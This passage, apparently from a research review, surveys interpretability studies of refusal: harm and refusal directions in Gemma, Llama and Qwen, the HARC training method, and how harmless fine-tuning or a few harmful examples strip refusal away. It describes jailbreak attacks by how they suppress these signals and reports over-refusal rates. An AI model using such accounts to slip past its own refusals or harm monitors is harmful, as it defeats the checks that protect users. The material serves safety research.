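The prompts make these rates hard to interpret. DeLeeuw's example of a prompt close to a hazard is a question about how the characteristics of airborne pathogens affect public-health planning, which a model has little reason to refuse. Many prompts also described a topic instead of asking a direct question. Gemma 2 2B had appeared unable to refuse, but it could separate the groups to some extent when the prompts were more explicit. On 100 such prompts in each group, it refused 16% of the ordinary ones, 24% of those with both uses and 67% of those close to a hazard.

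DeLeeuw also used a sparse autoencoder to examine Gemma 2. The model answered 84 of the 100 ordinary prompts, and features he had classed as refusal features were active in 82 of those answers. He suggests that these features may detect biology rather than hazard. They might instead respond to technical writing or to nearly any text, and only prompts on other subjects could show which. DeLeeuw chose the features statistically, and many represented general technical and governance vocabulary.

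Legal status or taboo may affect refusal more than biological danger does in some cases. Gemma 2 refused 25% to 50% of prompts about growing psilocybin mushrooms, an illegal but non-toxic drug, and none of the original prompts that were close to a hazard. Each percentage comes from only three or four prompts. A model could also reasonably treat drug production as a crime, a separate category of harm, without misjudging the biology. DeLeeuw, who built the project in one weekend, calls the drug comparison a pilot finding.

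### Two failures behind disguised requests

A model that complies with a disguised harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm without that recognition triggering a refusal. Both failures are possible whether the model's refusals depend on specific people, groups and substances or on a general notion of harm.

A model's reply gives some evidence of whether it recognized the specific harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that accept images, judges separately whether each reply shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds help. It calls a refusal that shows no such awareness a blind refusal, and warns that a damaged model can look safe by refusing blindly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) sorts replies in a similar way for assistants that see what the user sees. In the seven open models it tested, most unsafe answers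 came from a failure to recognize the harm.

A model can fail to recognize harm at different steps. In *Safety for Whom?*, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B usually identified what the user intended to do but not the harm that would result, while two other models often missed the intended action. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found failures at the same steps in recent models that control robots. Most often, the model missed the hazard because it misidentified an object. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, never recognized a doll as human-shaped. In other trials, a model named the object but did not work out the consequences, or understood both the object and the action but did not judge the action wrong.

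A reply without a warning is only weak evidence that the model missed the harm. Activations at the end of the request give a more direct test:

| | Harm not recognized | Harm recognized but not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | treats the request as ordinary | may describe the harm or warn about it, and helps anyway |
| Harm direction at the end of the request | close to harmless requests | close to harmful requests |
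| Remedy | teach the model to recognize the harm in this form, or give it the missing knowledge | strengthen the connection from harm to refusal |

The two failures can occur one after the other in a single answer, as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply to the prompt that hid the word "bomb".

Models may also fail to refuse undisguised harmful requests in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a harm direction taken from a well-resourced language still separated harmful from harmless prompts in these languages, although the scores were sometimes weaker or shifted. Adding or removing that direction changed refusal. In most failures, therefore, the model represented the harm but did not refuse. A small amount of calibration in the target language improved refusal for most pairs of model and language,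 but it would do little for a model that had no representation of the harm.

### Training harm and refusal together

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both failures in disguised requests and then tried to repair them. They computed harm and refusal directions much as Zhao and colleagues had. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32, and they moved apart in layers 20 to 28. They then measured successful requests from three kinds of attack at layer 27:

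| Attack | Harm at the end of the request | Refusal after the request | Harm during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | low | high |
| B | low | high | high |
| C | low | low | moderate |

Attack A is a clear case of harm without refusal. Attacks B and C hid the harm at first, but it became visible in the activations as the model wrote its answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that attacks work by suppressing one direction or both. Attack B doesn't fit that conclusion easily, since the refusal direction was active and the model still complied. A high value for that direction at one layer and token evidently isn't enough to make the model refuse.

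Their remedy, called HARC, trains the model to have high values along both directions on harmful requests and low values on harmless ones. Let h be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harm direction, and f the similarity between the activation after the request and the refusal direction. With a target m,

loss on a harmful request = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − f)

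loss on a harmless request = max(0, h) + max(0, f)

If m is 0.5 and a disguised request has h = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal value. The researchers applied the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch harm the model detects only while writing. They also trained the model on written refusals and penalized changes to its answers to harmless requests.

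They trained four late layers in each model, and the harm and refusal directions became more similar in those layers and the ones that followed. But each term of the loss raises one value separately, and nothing in the formula makes refusal depend on harm. A more direct test of the connection would be to add the harm direction before and after training and compare how much refusal increases.

The results were good on both sides of the trade-off. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks and the refusal rates on two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and CoCoNot:

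| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| HARC and preference training | 1.5% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
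| HARC and preference training | 26.0% | 5.7% | 9.4% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same examples, so the data alone don't explain HARC's advantage. HARC reduced over-refusal in three of the four comparisons with the original models and increased it slightly in the other. Adding preference training to HARC, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, made Llama more robust but more than doubled its refusals on CoCoNot. It made Qwen less robust.

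The gains depended on whether the model already had a harm signal. In Llama, attack B's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but attack C's fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC amplifies existing recognition of harm, and requests from attack C stayed close to harmless ones even after training. Those requests need the other remedy, teaching the model what they mean.

HARC also offers little protection against someone who can retrain the model, since about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo it. The researchers did not test attacks designed to evade it.

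### Refusal after harmless retraining

Developers often retrain a chat model on their own harmless data, which can unintentionally weaken refusal. Cao and colleagues found that the kind of data mattered. They trained eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in most cases on 1,600 examples from one of five datasets, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, their threshold for weakened refusal, in 84 of the 138 retrained models. Their probes still detected harm in models that complied with most harmful requests.

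| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal, in seven models | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca, programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

These runs adjusted a small set of added weights. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, but the maths problems raised OLMo 2 13B's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points. Training all the weights weakened refusal more, raising Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 53.5% and 84.4%.

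To find out what had changed, the researchers compared how well the original model's probe separated harmful from harmless requests before and after retraining:

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

retention = separation after retraining / separation before

Suppose harmful requests score 6 on average and harmless ones score 0, with a spread of 1, and retraining changes the averages to 3 and 0 and the spread to 1.25. The separation falls from 6 to 2.4, so retention is 0.4. The probe can still rank most harmful requests above harmless ones.

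| Median retention | End of the request | Decision position |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the decision position, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, which had stayed in place. With its original threshold, the probe at this position missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in models with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The more a model's compliance with harmful requests had risen, the less separation remained between harmful and harmless requests (correlation −0.87). Within a model, the harmful requests that it answered had moved furthest. This was a tendency, as the model still declined one request that had moved most of the way to the harmless average.

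The shift also came early. After 25 of 200 training steps, median retention at the decision position was 0.50, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This is consistent with the change in activations leading to the loss of refusal, but Cao and colleagues made no interventions and do not claim that one caused the other. Retraining also disrupted a probe for request length at the same position, though this disruption tracked refusal less closely. Part of the shift must therefore be a general effect of learning new ways to begin an answer.

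Refusal may be easier to lose than recognition partly because models learn it later. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo 3 7B through its training and found that its representation of moral content had formed by the end of pretraining. This representation rotated by about 40 degrees in post-training and then stayed stable. By contrast, the finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the closest equivalent in the base model, which is above chance but low. Removing the refusal direction left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged.

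Developers could use the surviving harm signal as a monitor, but it would be less reliable than the near-perfect separation suggests. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, median retention at the end of the request was 0.84 in models with weakened refusal. Even in the original models, the probe at that position flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources, along with 1% to 6% of harmless ones written to look harmful. At the decision position, the probe flagged 97% to 99% of the harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless ones. Using the signal to restore refusal is untested.
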